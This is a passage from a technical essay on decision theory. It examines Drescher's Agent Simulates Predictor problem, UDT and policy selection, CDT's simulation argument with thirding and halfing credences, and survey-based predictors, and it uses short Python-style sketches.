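A commenter on Slepnev's post called that axiom an unfair advantage. The agent can't have a matching axiom about the predictor, because each side could then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both systems would be inconsistent. The commenter argued that without the axiom, the predictor would find no proof of the agent's choice. Another commenter pointed out that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does in that case. If it fills the box by default, the agent retraces the failed search, takes both boxes and gets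 $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty by default, the agent gets $1,000 as before.

### Stronger axioms or a longer search

The loss depends on both the agent's long search and which side has the stronger axioms. For example, one side might use Peano arithmetic and the other ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), which can prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Opaque box |
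|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a limit | all Peano proofs | one box | full |
| all Peano proofs | ZFC proofs up to a limit | both boxes | empty |

In the first row, the agent can prove that anything the predictor proves about it is true. It can also prove that the predictor will find a proof of what the agent does, since Peano arithmetic can trace any program that stops. The agent therefore has a short proof that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does, which links the contents of the box to its choice. It searches for proofs of the highest payoffs first. It finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000, but it finds one that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

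In the second row, the agent checks the result of the predictor's limited search. Whatever the result, two-boxing provably pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor can prove that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the box empty.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, describes a version of these cases with more powerful oracles. It also mentions a finite version in which the agent and the predictor both have limited computing power, but one has a much higher limit.

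One could defend the losing agent by pointing out that it can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, so it has no proof that the forecast will be right. This defence is reasonable for an agent that accepts only what it can prove, but it would be less convincing for a human player who has been told that the predictor is reliable.

### When each side runs the other

It may seem simpler to let each program run the other:

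```
def predictor():
    return agent()

def agent():
    forecast = predictor()
    return best_reply(forecast)
```

`agent()` calls `predictor()`, which calls `agent()` again, so neither function ever returns. Faster machines wouldn't help, because a program that simulates another step by step has to take at least as many steps as the other program, plus some more to use the result. If the agent and the predictor simulated each other this way, each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible. At most one of them can run the other to the end, and in Drescher's story that is the agent.

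Proof searches with a length limit avoid the regress because neither side runs the other. A short proof can show what a very long program returns, as the five-step argument does for `agent()`. A proof can also follow a program's run step by step, but it is long because writing out a machine's memory after each of T steps can take about T² symbols, far too many for a predictor with a small limit. Making each simulation stop at random also avoids the regress.

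An agent that can run the predictor can also prove it wrong:

```
def contrary():
    return 3 - predictor()
```

An agent might take one box if the predictor forecasts that it will take two, and both if the predictor forecasts one. No predictor can forecast this agent correctly if the agent can run that predictor to the end. The predictor in Drescher's problem can therefore be reliable only about some of the agents with more computing power than it has, such as those that always take the better-paying action once they know the forecast.

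### Is the predictor a rock?

Nesov, who didn't think the problem showed a fault in UDT, said in an early discussion that the predictor as described was in effect a rock, because its forecast didn't depend on the agent's decision. The agent loses only because the person posing the problem has argued, from outside the predictor's own reasoning, that the rock must have "two boxes" written on it. Any agent that meets such a rock should take both boxes.

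Slepnev answered that a human can win in this situation and UDT can't. Nesov thought the human and the UDT agent faced different problems, one with a full box and one with an empty box. Listing the problems side by side and labeling each with the agent that faces it doesn't let an agent choose between them. Nesov saw this as another case of explicit dependence bias.

Drescher accepted that the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's choice in UDT's sense, but questioned whether that was the right sense for making decisions, saying that "the fact that UDT itself says so is insufficient reason to agree." Nesov replied that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might prove strong enough to settle this case too.

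Thirteen years after Nesov's comment, Dai replied by describing how the predictor might reason. UDT1.1 doesn't revise its weights when it makes an observation, but it does take account of any mathematical fact it works out. With enough computing power, the agent will simulate the predictor, treat the forecast as known, and prefer two boxes whatever the forecast is. The predictor therefore forecasts two-boxing. Unlike a rock, it bases its forecast on how the agent is built.

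Replacing the agent with the single line `return 1` supports Dai's side. The predictor quickly proves that this program takes one box, so it fills the opaque box, whereas a rock's forecast would stay the same. But Nesov also has a point, because a different output may not be enough to change the forecast. If the agent ran a calculation too complicated for the predictor to reason about before returning 1, it would find whatever the predictor puts in the opaque box by default.

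Nesov's account of ambient control shows why the extra computing power hurts the agent. The output of `world2()` is a constant too, and the agent controls it by reasoning from its own choice to the prediction. In Drescher's problem, the agent can work out the prediction without reasoning from its own choice, and the prediction then no longer looks like something it can affect.

A reader asked why UDT wouldn't take one box anyway, as it does when it can see a million dollars in a transparent box. In the transparent-box case, the agent receives "full" as an input and considers what its policy would do in other world programs or at other calls. Here the forecast is a theorem about the only world program. No program with a different forecast has any weight, so the agent gains nothing by ignoring what it knows. Slepnev replied that the agent also can't prove that one-boxing leads to a forecast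 of one-boxing, because it doesn't know that its search will use only a small part of its computing power.

### Demanding nine dollars

The same problem arises in bargaining. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* describes a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that UDT is a very good predictor.

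The human reasons that the agent will foresee any number they write and choose the best reply, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which gets it $1, because any other number would get it nothing. The human gets $9 despite having less computing power. They couldn't do better by writing 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

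Nesov called this player a "$9 rock". Dai again replied that the player is reasoning about how the agent decides. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 no matter what it predicted, the human would do best to write 5 too. The agent should still write 1 against an actual rock with a 9 on it. To tell the human from the rock, the agent has to consider why its opponent demands $9 as well as the amount.

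*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* starts from an idea in functional decision theory, that a problem is fair if the predictor responds only to the agent's decision and not to how the agent reaches it. By that standard, Drescher's problem looks unfair, since a predictor with limited resources can follow only some ways of reaching a decision. Some people think ability can simply be a handicap. In one reply, the person who asked the question pointed out that players in some games have a reason to gang up on anyone who becomes too rational.

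Slepnev agreed that the problem seemed unfair in spirit. Slepnev had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems, one of which is single-player games, and this problem fits none of them. But Slepnev had no such definition for ordinary programs without oracles. Another participant thought fairness mattered less than whether a problem captures something about real life, as this one does about bargaining.

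The person who asked the question suspected that a theory that does well here must do badly elsewhere. The other participant suggested combining two theories in one agent, which would identify the kind of problem it faced and then use the better theory for it. That could work, but only if the predictor can also follow how the agent identifies the problem. If the agent needs a long calculation to recognize Drescher's problem, it may be too hard to predict by the time it finishes.

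### Deciding before the calculation is finished

Slepnev said the problem was that the formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. The agent could prove this, but it has no rule for acting on the result. Finding the long proof of what is in the box would do no harm if the agent then ignored it.

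A shorter limit would prevent the agent from retracing the predictor's computation, but also from solving problems that need a long search. Ideally the agent would decide for itself when to stop searching. It would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have worked out that the predictor will reward it for stopping, and there may be no such moment.

Abram Demski proposed a more general method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves the probabilities as it runs for longer. An early stage of the inductor picks a policy, and the agent then carries on computing and does what the policy prescribes for the results. In outline:

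```
def agent():
    policy = choose_policy(early_beliefs())
    facts = long_calculation()
    return policy(facts)
```

This turns mathematical facts into inputs. In Drescher's problem, the early stage hasn't calculated the forecast, so it can still believe that a policy of one-boxing goes with a forecast of one-boxing. It chooses the policy "take one box, whatever the long calculation shows". A predictor that can follow the first line of `agent()` fills the box. The agent then calculates that the box is full and still takes only that box. If nobody were predicting the agent's choice and it had to find which of two boxes held a prize, the early stage could choose a policy that used the result of the calculation.

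Demski thought this method gets Drescher's problem right without giving very bad answers in game theory, but also called it ["just a dirty trick"](*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*) that brings no insight.

The method also does not specify how early the early stage should be. If it is too early, its probabilities are chaotic and may produce a poor policy, but if it is too late, they already reflect the facts the agent needed to ignore. Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether a still earlier stage of the inductor could make this choice, though someone would then have to choose that earlier stage.

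### Learning from many rounds

Drescher's problem looks fairer if the agent faces it repeatedly. Suppose that in each round the agent and the predictor both have enough computing power to work out what happened in all the earlier rounds, and that the predictor is a logical inductor. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor eventually learns to expect it, whatever code the agent uses. Then only the agent's policy matters, which was the condition for fairness.

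*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) defines an agent as an infinite sequence of computable functions and uses logical inductors for its beliefs. The theory gives a formal sense in which Drescher's problem is fair. But according to the write-up, basic questions about the theory's performance are unsettled, and its current form has several problems.

Repetition helps only if the predictor learns from what the agent does. A powerful learning agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough will lead such a predictor to fill the box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the same agent learns to take both boxes. A critic of Drescher's problem also asked how an agent could know that a much weaker predictor would be right in the first round. The agent would need earlier evidence, perhaps from meeting many other predictors.

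### Which facts an agent should ignore

The wider issue is whether an agent should ever choose as though it didn't know a mathematical fact that it has worked out. Counterfactual mugging tests this if Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for the $100 when the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give even and odd a weight of one half each, so it pays, as it would with a coin. An agent that has proved the digit is even finds no world program in which it is odd, so it refuses. With policy selection, the agent still pays if its early stage chose the policy before knowing the digit.

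Dai thought the obvious lesson of both Drescher's problem and the demand game was to ignore such facts, but that how to do so without causing other trouble was still an open problem. In the demand game, for example, if a player gains by fixing its demand before it works out the other's, both players have a reason to do so, and they may both write 9 and get nothing.

Some people would therefore have agents ignore observations, as UDT does, but always use the results of their calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in many ordinary Newcomb-like problems. It does badly when Omega uses digits of π, but its defenders doubt that such cases are common. They suggest that the agent could handle such a case by binding itself in advance, for example by building another agent to make the choice.

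A researcher who worked on the question with Demski concluded that no agent can get the full benefit of both learning facts and ignoring them. An agent must either use a fact or ignore it when choosing how to respond to that fact. Committing in advance doesn't avoid this choice. In Drescher's problem, an agent that has already worked out the forecast sees no gain in building a one-boxing successor, so it would have to build one before working out the forecast.

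## Whether the agent might be the predictor's simulation

A two-boxer reasons from the premise that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. The agent in Slepnev's `world()` cannot know this, because the program runs `agent()` twice with no input and the agent cannot tell the two runs apart. If its reasoning includes the thought "the predictor has already acted", that thought is false in the first run, which happens before the predictor acts.

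An agent that might be in the first run has a causal reason to take one box, because its choice there causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If this is right, a predictor that simulates the player changes what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers don't need UDT to justify their choice.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Several people independently came up with the idea that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, mentions a paper he wrote on it twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson proposed it in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis posted it a month later. David Lewis came close in 1979 when he wrote that the best way to predict a player would be to put a replica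 of the player in a replica of the predicament and watch. In 2026, Neal found it strange that Lewis and others had described such simulations without noticing that the player might be one.

Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor contains a second copy of the player. The player could base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of a childhood summer camp and a few other words have an odd total number of letters, so the predictor must be able to forecast everything the choice might depend on. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete". Readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve a small part of the brain. One reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could check whether the player knew and accepted it. If so, the predictor could forecast one-boxing without simulating anyone, and the argument would no longer apply.

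Suppose, though, that the predictor does run a simulation. Let *s* be the player's credence, or degree of belief, in being the simulated player. CDT varies the choice in the player's own run and holds the other run fixed. In the simulated run, taking one box instead of two adds $1,000,000 to what the real player receives. In the real run, it costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

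1,000,000*s* − 1,000(1 − *s*).

The gain is positive whenever *s* is above 1/1001, so two-boxing is better only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure of being the real player. At even odds the gain is $499,500. Neal gives the same figure, as do Cooper and colleagues.

Substitution gave one-boxing an advantage of $999,000, exactly twice the advantage under CDT, because substitution changes both calls at once, while CDT changes one call and averages over which one it might be.

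EDT also recommends one box here, so this version of the problem can't show which of the two theories is correct. Neal uses this to defend CDT against the many people who feel drawn to one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong and count that as evidence for EDT. If only a simulation could make a predictor so accurate, CDT recommends one box too. For less accurate predictors that rely on statistics, Neal still recommends taking both boxes.

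A two-boxer can object that the player in Newcomb's problem is supposed to know that the boxes are already set up, so anyone unsure of this isn't in Newcomb's problem. Neal accepts this as one reading of the story, but says that it makes a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor impossible, because the only way to make the predictor accurate enough deprives the player of that knowledge.

Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would surely advise taking both. Neal points out that the friend may not be there, since the predictor might simulate the player without the friend. This weakens Nozick's argument, but a friend who knew they were advising the real player could still recommend both boxes and be right that taking both yields more money.

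### Whether the simulation has a point of view

The argument works only if the player could turn out to be the simulation. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves as a person would but experiences nothing. If so, the player, who does have experiences, can conclude that they are the real player and take both boxes. Neal thinks people who hold this view should treat the zombie's forecast like a statistical one.

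However, an accurate zombie would go through the same reasoning. If the player thinks "I am conscious, so I am real, so I should take both boxes", the simulation produces the same words and the same choice, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The player is right about being real but gets only $1,000. A two-boxer can accept this, because the box was already empty when the player chose. But players who reason this way do no better than those who never thought about consciousness.

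Neal thinks a predictor would need to simulate the player to reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, because some players' choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. The predictor would have to measure the player's brain in great detail, simulate the room as well, and finish before the real player starts to deliberate. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, since no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, but nobody knows whether thought depends on details that fine. Neal guesses that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the player, but that for some people it would often make a different choice.

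### Whose money it is

The simulated player never receives any money, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after getting its answer. CDT recommends one box only if the simulated player wants the real one to be rich. A player who would not care about the real player if they were the simulation should assume that they are real, because a simulated player's choice would not affect anything they care about. CDT and EDT then disagree as before.

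Aaronson assumes that the goal is the real player's earnings. Neal argues that indifference to those earnings would be bizarre, since the two players have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure that it isn't the real one. Neal also doubts that caring about "me" alone is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

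That last step is open to question, because people commonly care about their own future without feeling the same way about a duplicate's. But the argument doesn't require much sympathy. If the player is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, it is enough to value a dollar for the real player at a thousandth of a dollar for themselves. A player who plans to give the winnings to charity, as Neal suggests, doesn't need any sympathy.

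Identical twins are a harder case, because each twin receives their own payoff. Suppose two selfish copies sit in identical rooms, and neither knows whether they are the first player or the second. Each still knows that defecting would get them 2 more whatever the other does, so being unsure which player they are gives them no causal reason to cooperate. The program `twins()` suggests otherwise because it returns the first player's payoff even when the agent's choice is the second player's move. A CDT agent that cared only about that payoff, and gave even odds to being in either call, would cooperate, because cooperating would raise the payoff by 3 if it were the second player and lower it by 2 if it were the first. The argument from simulation therefore depends on everyone involved wanting the same thing, which is more plausible for a simulation than for a twin.

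### What the simulated player hears

In most versions of the story, Omega never lies. But a simulated player has to hear what the real one will hear, including "I have already filled the box or left it empty", which isn't yet true. A player who trusted Omega completely would conclude that they were real, set *s* to zero and take both boxes. The simulated player would trust Omega just as much and wrongly reach the same conclusion. In counterfactual mugging, the simulated player also hears something false, that the coin landed on the losing side.

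If the player does doubt Omega's word, a CDT agent will now pay in counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the agent receives the input "heads" once whichever way the coin lands, so it can't infer from that input how the coin landed, and it has even odds of being the simulation in the tails world. Agreeing to pay adds $10,000 if it is the simulation and costs $100 if it isn't. The expected gain is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure for the expected gain before the toss.

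Omega could avoid lying to the simulated player by saying, "Either I am simulating you to find out what you will choose, or I have already filled the box based on that simulation." This is true in both the simulation and the real run, and CDT still takes one box if the player cares about the real money. But the statement tells the player that they might be in the simulation. CDT's argument for taking one box depends on that doubt, which Newcomb's original story doesn't mention. UDT doesn't need to determine whether Omega is honest, because it treats "heads" only as an input.

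A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player finds when they open the box. Another reader suggested that the predictor could stop the simulation once it knew the choice. This would work for a player who cares only about the real money, but a player who valued simulated money for its own sake would need to know what the simulated box contains before choosing.

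### Dividing credence when the predictor simulates only sometimes

Even odds of being the simulation seem natural when there is always one simulated run and one real one. But in `toss` with R = 0.75, the predictor runs the agent only half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to divide the agent's credence between being simulated and being real.

The first, *halfing*, keeps each world at its original probability of one half. The agent then divides the simulating world's half equally between the two runs there, so its credence in being the simulation is 1/4. The second, *thirding*, assigns credence in proportion to the expected number of runs of each kind. That number is one half for simulated runs, for real runs in the simulating world, and for real runs in the other world, so each kind gets a credence of 1/3.

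The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty falls asleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first awakening. Each time she wakes, she must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Halfers say 1/2 because she knew all along that she would wake up. Thirders say 1/3 because, over many repetitions, a third of the awakenings follow heads.

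Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, partly because of a bet. On each awakening, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she always accepts, she wins $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, so she profits on average. A thirder expects each bet to gain about 33 cents and accepts. A halfer who considers each bet separately expects to lose 50 cents and refuses.

In `toss` with R = 0.75, halfers and thirders both one-box, with an expected gain of $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder. They can disagree when the predictor is barely better than chance. At R = 0.5008, one-boxing pays $600 more on average than two-boxing. A thirder takes one box, but a halfer takes both because they give less than 1/1001 probability to being the simulation.

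The halfer's answer also depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. In `flip`, the predictor always runs the agent and sometimes reverses the result, so every world contains two runs and both methods give even odds that the agent is the simulation. At R = 0.5008, a halfer in `flip` takes one box. Yet `flip` and `toss` give a deterministic agent the same average payouts. Thirding leads to one-boxing in both whenever R is above 0.5005, the threshold derived earlier from average payouts.

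Thirding also implies that even a slight suspicion of being simulated can make one-boxing better by CDT's standards. Suppose the player is 99% sure that the predictor relies on statistics that the choice can't affect, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it simulates each player once. One-boxing is then worth about $8,900 more than two-boxing. With these stakes, any probability of simulation above one in a thousand is enough to favor one-boxing. Neal sets such cases aside by assuming that the player knows how the predictor works. A player who is less certain of that would find it hard to follow Neal's advice to take both boxes.

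### What CDT can endorse

Thirding agrees with the average payouts for a general reason. Suppose the agent makes one-boxing slightly more likely in every run. The effect on its average payout is the sum of the effects of changing each run separately, each weighted by the expected number of times that run occurs. Thirding uses the same weights, divided by the expected total number of runs. So if CDT with these credences could find an improvement on a policy, a small change in that policy would raise the average payout. The ex ante optimal policy already has the highest average payout, so CDT can't find an improvement on it.

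Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved this in 1997 for problems in which the dependence comes from exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extended it to other kinds of predictors and twins, provided their dependence functions are differentiable, which rules out jumps and sharp corners. They call a policy compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it in every other run has no reason to depart from it in this one. Under thirding, the ex ante optimal policies are always compatible with CDT, but much worse policies may be too.

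Neal's predictor that goes by a majority of three simulations is an example. With three simulated runs and one real one, the agent gives a credence of 3/4 to being a simulation. Its vote decides the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) if each of them takes one box with probability *p*. The expected gain from one-boxing in a single run is therefore

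(3/4) · 2*p*(1 − *p*) · 1,000,000 − (1/4) · 1,000.

| Policy | Gain from one-boxing in a single run | Does CDT endorse it? | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| always take both | −$250 | yes | $1,000 |
| take one with probability 0.000167 | $0 | yes | $999.92 |
| take one with probability 0.999833 | $0 | yes | $1,000,000.08 |
| always take one | −$250 | no | $1,000,000 |

An agent that expects to take both boxes in the other runs knows that two simulations will outvote it if it takes one. Taking one box would then gain nothing, and would lose $1,000 if this were the real run. So CDT endorses taking both boxes every time and receiving $1,000. It also rejects always taking one box, because two one-boxing simulations are already enough to fill the box. By taking both boxes instead, the agent gains $1,000 if it is the real player and loses nothing if it isn't.

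Neal presents only the policy with the highest payout and points out that it is stable, meaning that an agent that considered a slightly higher or lower probability would have a reason to return to it. Requiring stability rules out the policy that pays $999.92, which is the worst possible policy. But always taking both boxes is also stable. In the first version of the twins' story in Cooper and colleagues, CDT similarly endorses three policies for Dorothea: the best one, the worst one, and always defecting.

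To choose the best of the policies that CDT endorses, an agent would have to compare the average payouts of whole policies, as UDT does. It could then adopt the best policy without first working out its credences.

For dependence functions with jumps, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable method of assigning credences always lets CDT endorse the best policy. A reasonable method gives some credence to every exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't occur. In the example of the demon that poisons the wine if there is any chance of the agent drinking it, suppose the agent plans never to drink. If it is the real agent, the wine is good, so a single drink would be worth having. If it is part of the demon's forecast, choosing to drink would cause the wine to be poisoned, but the real agent would still follow the plan and not drink it. A single departure from the plan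 therefore helps in the first case and does no harm in the second, so CDT can't endorse the plan, although it is the best policy.

### Choosing without a probability for each call

UDT doesn't require a probability that the agent is in one or the other of `world()`'s two calls. Cooper and colleagues note that in the simulation argument, the agent can influence either the prediction or the physical choice, but not both. Under UDT, the agent's output determines both.

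The difference shows up when the predictor doesn't run the agent. Suppose it instead reads the agent's code and finds a short proof of what the code returns. There is no simulation, so *s* is zero and the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has proved this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A UDT agent takes one box, as in `world2()`, if it can work out that the prediction matches its output.

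A defender of CDT could say that the agent should still identify with the forecast. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is bound to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy, even if it doesn't simulate anything. They develop this into a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which gives each predictor or twin a weight that reflects how its behaviour changes when the agent slightly changes its policy. The agent's credences come from these weights, and the best policy is again among those that CDT endorses.

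The weights aren't unique, however. For a perfect predictor, a weight of 1 gives the agent a credence of 1/2 in being the forecast, and its choice then fully determines the forecast. A weight of 2 is also allowed, which raises the credence to 2/3 but halves the effect of the agent's choice on the forecast. CDT endorses the same policy with either weight. It is hard to see 1/2 or 2/3 as a belief about where the agent is, since the situation is the same in both cases. These credences look more like parts of a calculation that reproduces what the average payouts already show.

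### Human players and digital ones

If the player is a program on an ordinary digital computer, the practical difficulties disappear. A predictor can forecast the player's choice perfectly by copying the program's entire state and running the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. Neal finds this interesting but insists that it is "*not* the standard Newcomb problem", which is about how humans should decide. Neal doubts that the right choice for an AI must also be right for a human, and thinks the digital case may raise new questions about consciousness. For example, do two computers running the same program in identical surroundings contain two conscious beings or one? If they contain two, does a single computer also contain two when it performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors?

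These questions matter to a CDT agent, which has to count the runs before it can divide its credence between them. Suppose the predictor's computer guards against errors by performing every operation three times and taking the majority result. If this counts as one simulation, CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500. If it counts as three, CDT endorses taking both boxes every time. UDT gives the same answer under either count, because it chooses a single output for all three. The best reply to Neal is therefore that the unsettled questions about consciousness make the digital problem harder to solve only with CDT.

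Neal's account of human players also makes the two problems more alike. Neal thinks a human player might be the simulation because of the functionalist view that a machine could carry out a person's deliberation. If the simulation were exact, the human's situation would have the structure of `world()`, with one process running in two places. Neal has a stronger case for doubting that it could be exact. A simulation that sometimes reasons differently from the player is more like `old_agent()`, and anyone applying Slepnev's program to people has to show that the simulation and the player would still make the same choice.

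## Which parts of the world count as running the agent's code

Nobody today can simulate a person's brain, but a predictor can look at how similar people have chosen. Neal describes in detail how to build such a predictor and recommends taking both boxes from it. Neal doesn't specify how the people in the predictor's data made their choices, so whoever writes the world program has to, and whether the program favours taking one box or both depends on what they specify.

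### Predicting from categories

The predictor sorts people into categories using facts that are easy to find out. One of Neal's categories is people who were born in North America, have not taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The facts don't have to cause anyone's choice. For example, height probably has little effect on how people think about boxes, but shorter people are more often women, who may choose differently on average.

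The predictor also needs to know what fraction of each category takes one box. Asking people isn't reliable, because what they say they would do often differs from what they actually do. So the predictor draws a sample from each category, persuades these people that they face a real Newcomb problem, and watches what they do. It has no record of success yet, so it has to fake one, perhaps by bribing others to say that it predicted them correctly. If the results don't support the accuracy it announced, it starts again with new people and a lower figure. Once the announced accuracy matches what it can achieve, it can tell later participants the truth.

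Suppose that 80% of people are in category A, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. The obvious rule is to forecast two-boxing for everyone in A and one-boxing for everyone in B. This correctly forecasts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in B and for a random 14% (approximately) of the people in A. It then correctly forecasts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

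At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000 if participants don't know their own category. This is plausible when the categories depend on brain volume or genes. Participants who know both their category and the predictor's rule can work out the chance of a full box before choosing, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it.

Neal argues for taking both boxes because the choice and the contents are linked only by common causes, such as upbringing, which affected both the participant and the people in the sample. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet. A participant there may not know which differences the predictor uses or how they influence anyone's choice. But Neal thinks that a participant who knew the links would take both boxes, whatever they were, so a participant who doesn't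 know them should do the same.

The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor that bases its prediction on a gene. A participant who took a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result, so they don't need the test to decide. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem, because the participant's choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. Anyone who assumes that this makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

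### The same survey as two programs

Here are two programs for a predictor that relies on a survey. Both use `payout`, which fills the opaque box according to a guess and then runs the agent:

```
def old_data(votes):
    return payout(majority(votes))

def shared_data(habits, k):
    votes = habits + [agent()] * k
    return payout(majority(votes))
```

The function `majority` returns 1 or 2, whichever is more common in the list. To keep the code short, the predictor uses the majority in the agent's category and doesn't try to equalize its error rates.

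In `old_data`, the list `votes` records what people chose before the agent arrived. Nothing in it depends on `agent()`, so output 2 wins by $1,000. In `shared_data`, *k* of the people in the sample use the same decision procedure as the agent, and `habits` lists the choices of everyone else. The second line adds *k* copies of the agent's output to that list. For a sample of 100 people, the payouts might be:

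| People who run `agent()` | Others who take one box | Others who take both | Payout for output 1 | Payout for output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 40 | 35 | 25 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If ten people share the agent's procedure, the agent influences the survey but can't change the majority, as it could with 40. If the predictor instead copied one randomly chosen person from the sample, each person who shared the procedure would slightly increase the agent's influence on the prediction, and one-boxing would be better whenever more than one person in a thousand used the procedure.

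The survey results can't show which program is right. In the last row, an agent that returns 1 produces 75 votes for one box, but so would 75 people who chose one box by habit. Neal's deception makes `shared_data` a more natural program, since the people in the sample believe they are in the same situation as the later participants. If both groups use the same procedure, they run it on nearly the same input.

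Neal's argument about unknown causal links applies CDT to each possible set of links and then combines the results, so it isn't a separate reason to accept CDT. A participant could know every link, including that 40 people in the sample reasoned exactly as the participant does, and substitution would still favour taking one box. Neal would hold those 40 choices fixed because they are in the past.

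*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by MacAskill, uses a similar predictor to argue against the theory. In its example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the player's nationality. Functional decision theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Several readers replied that taking both boxes is correct here, because an English player cannot get the million either way.

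Demski was less sure that nationality is independent of the choice. Suppose a player two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the player's reasoning led to one box instead, those 10% might take one box too. Demski added that this might not be enough to change the forecast, as in the middle row of the table.

### One prediction for everybody

Neal also describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and no one's otherwise. Participants learn only the size of the majority, so if it is 80%, they know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box.

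Participants who see themselves as typical will treat their own choice as evidence about the majority. If they start with even odds and then decide to take one box, the probability that most people do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet within any one population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box. One-boxers therefore can't defend their choice by saying they end up richer. Neal hopes that people who see this will find two-boxing more acceptable in the standard problem too.

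The program is `shared_data` again, with the whole population in place of the sample. Suppose that 80% take one box, and that a fraction *s* of the population does so by running the agent's procedure. If that procedure returned 2, the share of one-boxers would fall to 0.8 − *s*. The majority changes only if *s* is above 0.3, and below that the agent should take both boxes, as Neal says. Above it, everyone who uses the procedure gets $1,000,000 if it returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2. (The predictor would also announce a different figure, which this simple program ignores.)

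Neal's comparison between rich and poor participants doesn't rule this out, because it compares people who made different choices under the same forecast, while substitution compares what one procedure gets for each of its possible outputs. Still, few participants would have good reason to think that 30% of the population shares their procedure. Neal suggests drawing participants from a group they know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

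### The smoking lesion

In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking is pleasant and harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but only because a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Susan knows this and wonders whether to smoke. As far as Neal knows, everybody agrees that she should. If cancer costs her 100 and smoking is worth 1, a program for her case is:

```
def susan(lesion):
    health = -100 if lesion else 0
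    return health + (1 if agent() == "smoke" else 0)
```

The program has the same structure as `payout`, and smoking adds 1 with or without the lesion. But the program doesn't show how the lesion makes people smoke. If the lesion gives them an urge, the programmer can pass that urge to the agent as an input. Smoking is still the better output for either input, assuming Susan enjoys it with or without the urge. Defenders of EDT reach the same answer with the *tickle defence*, the argument that once Susan notices the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

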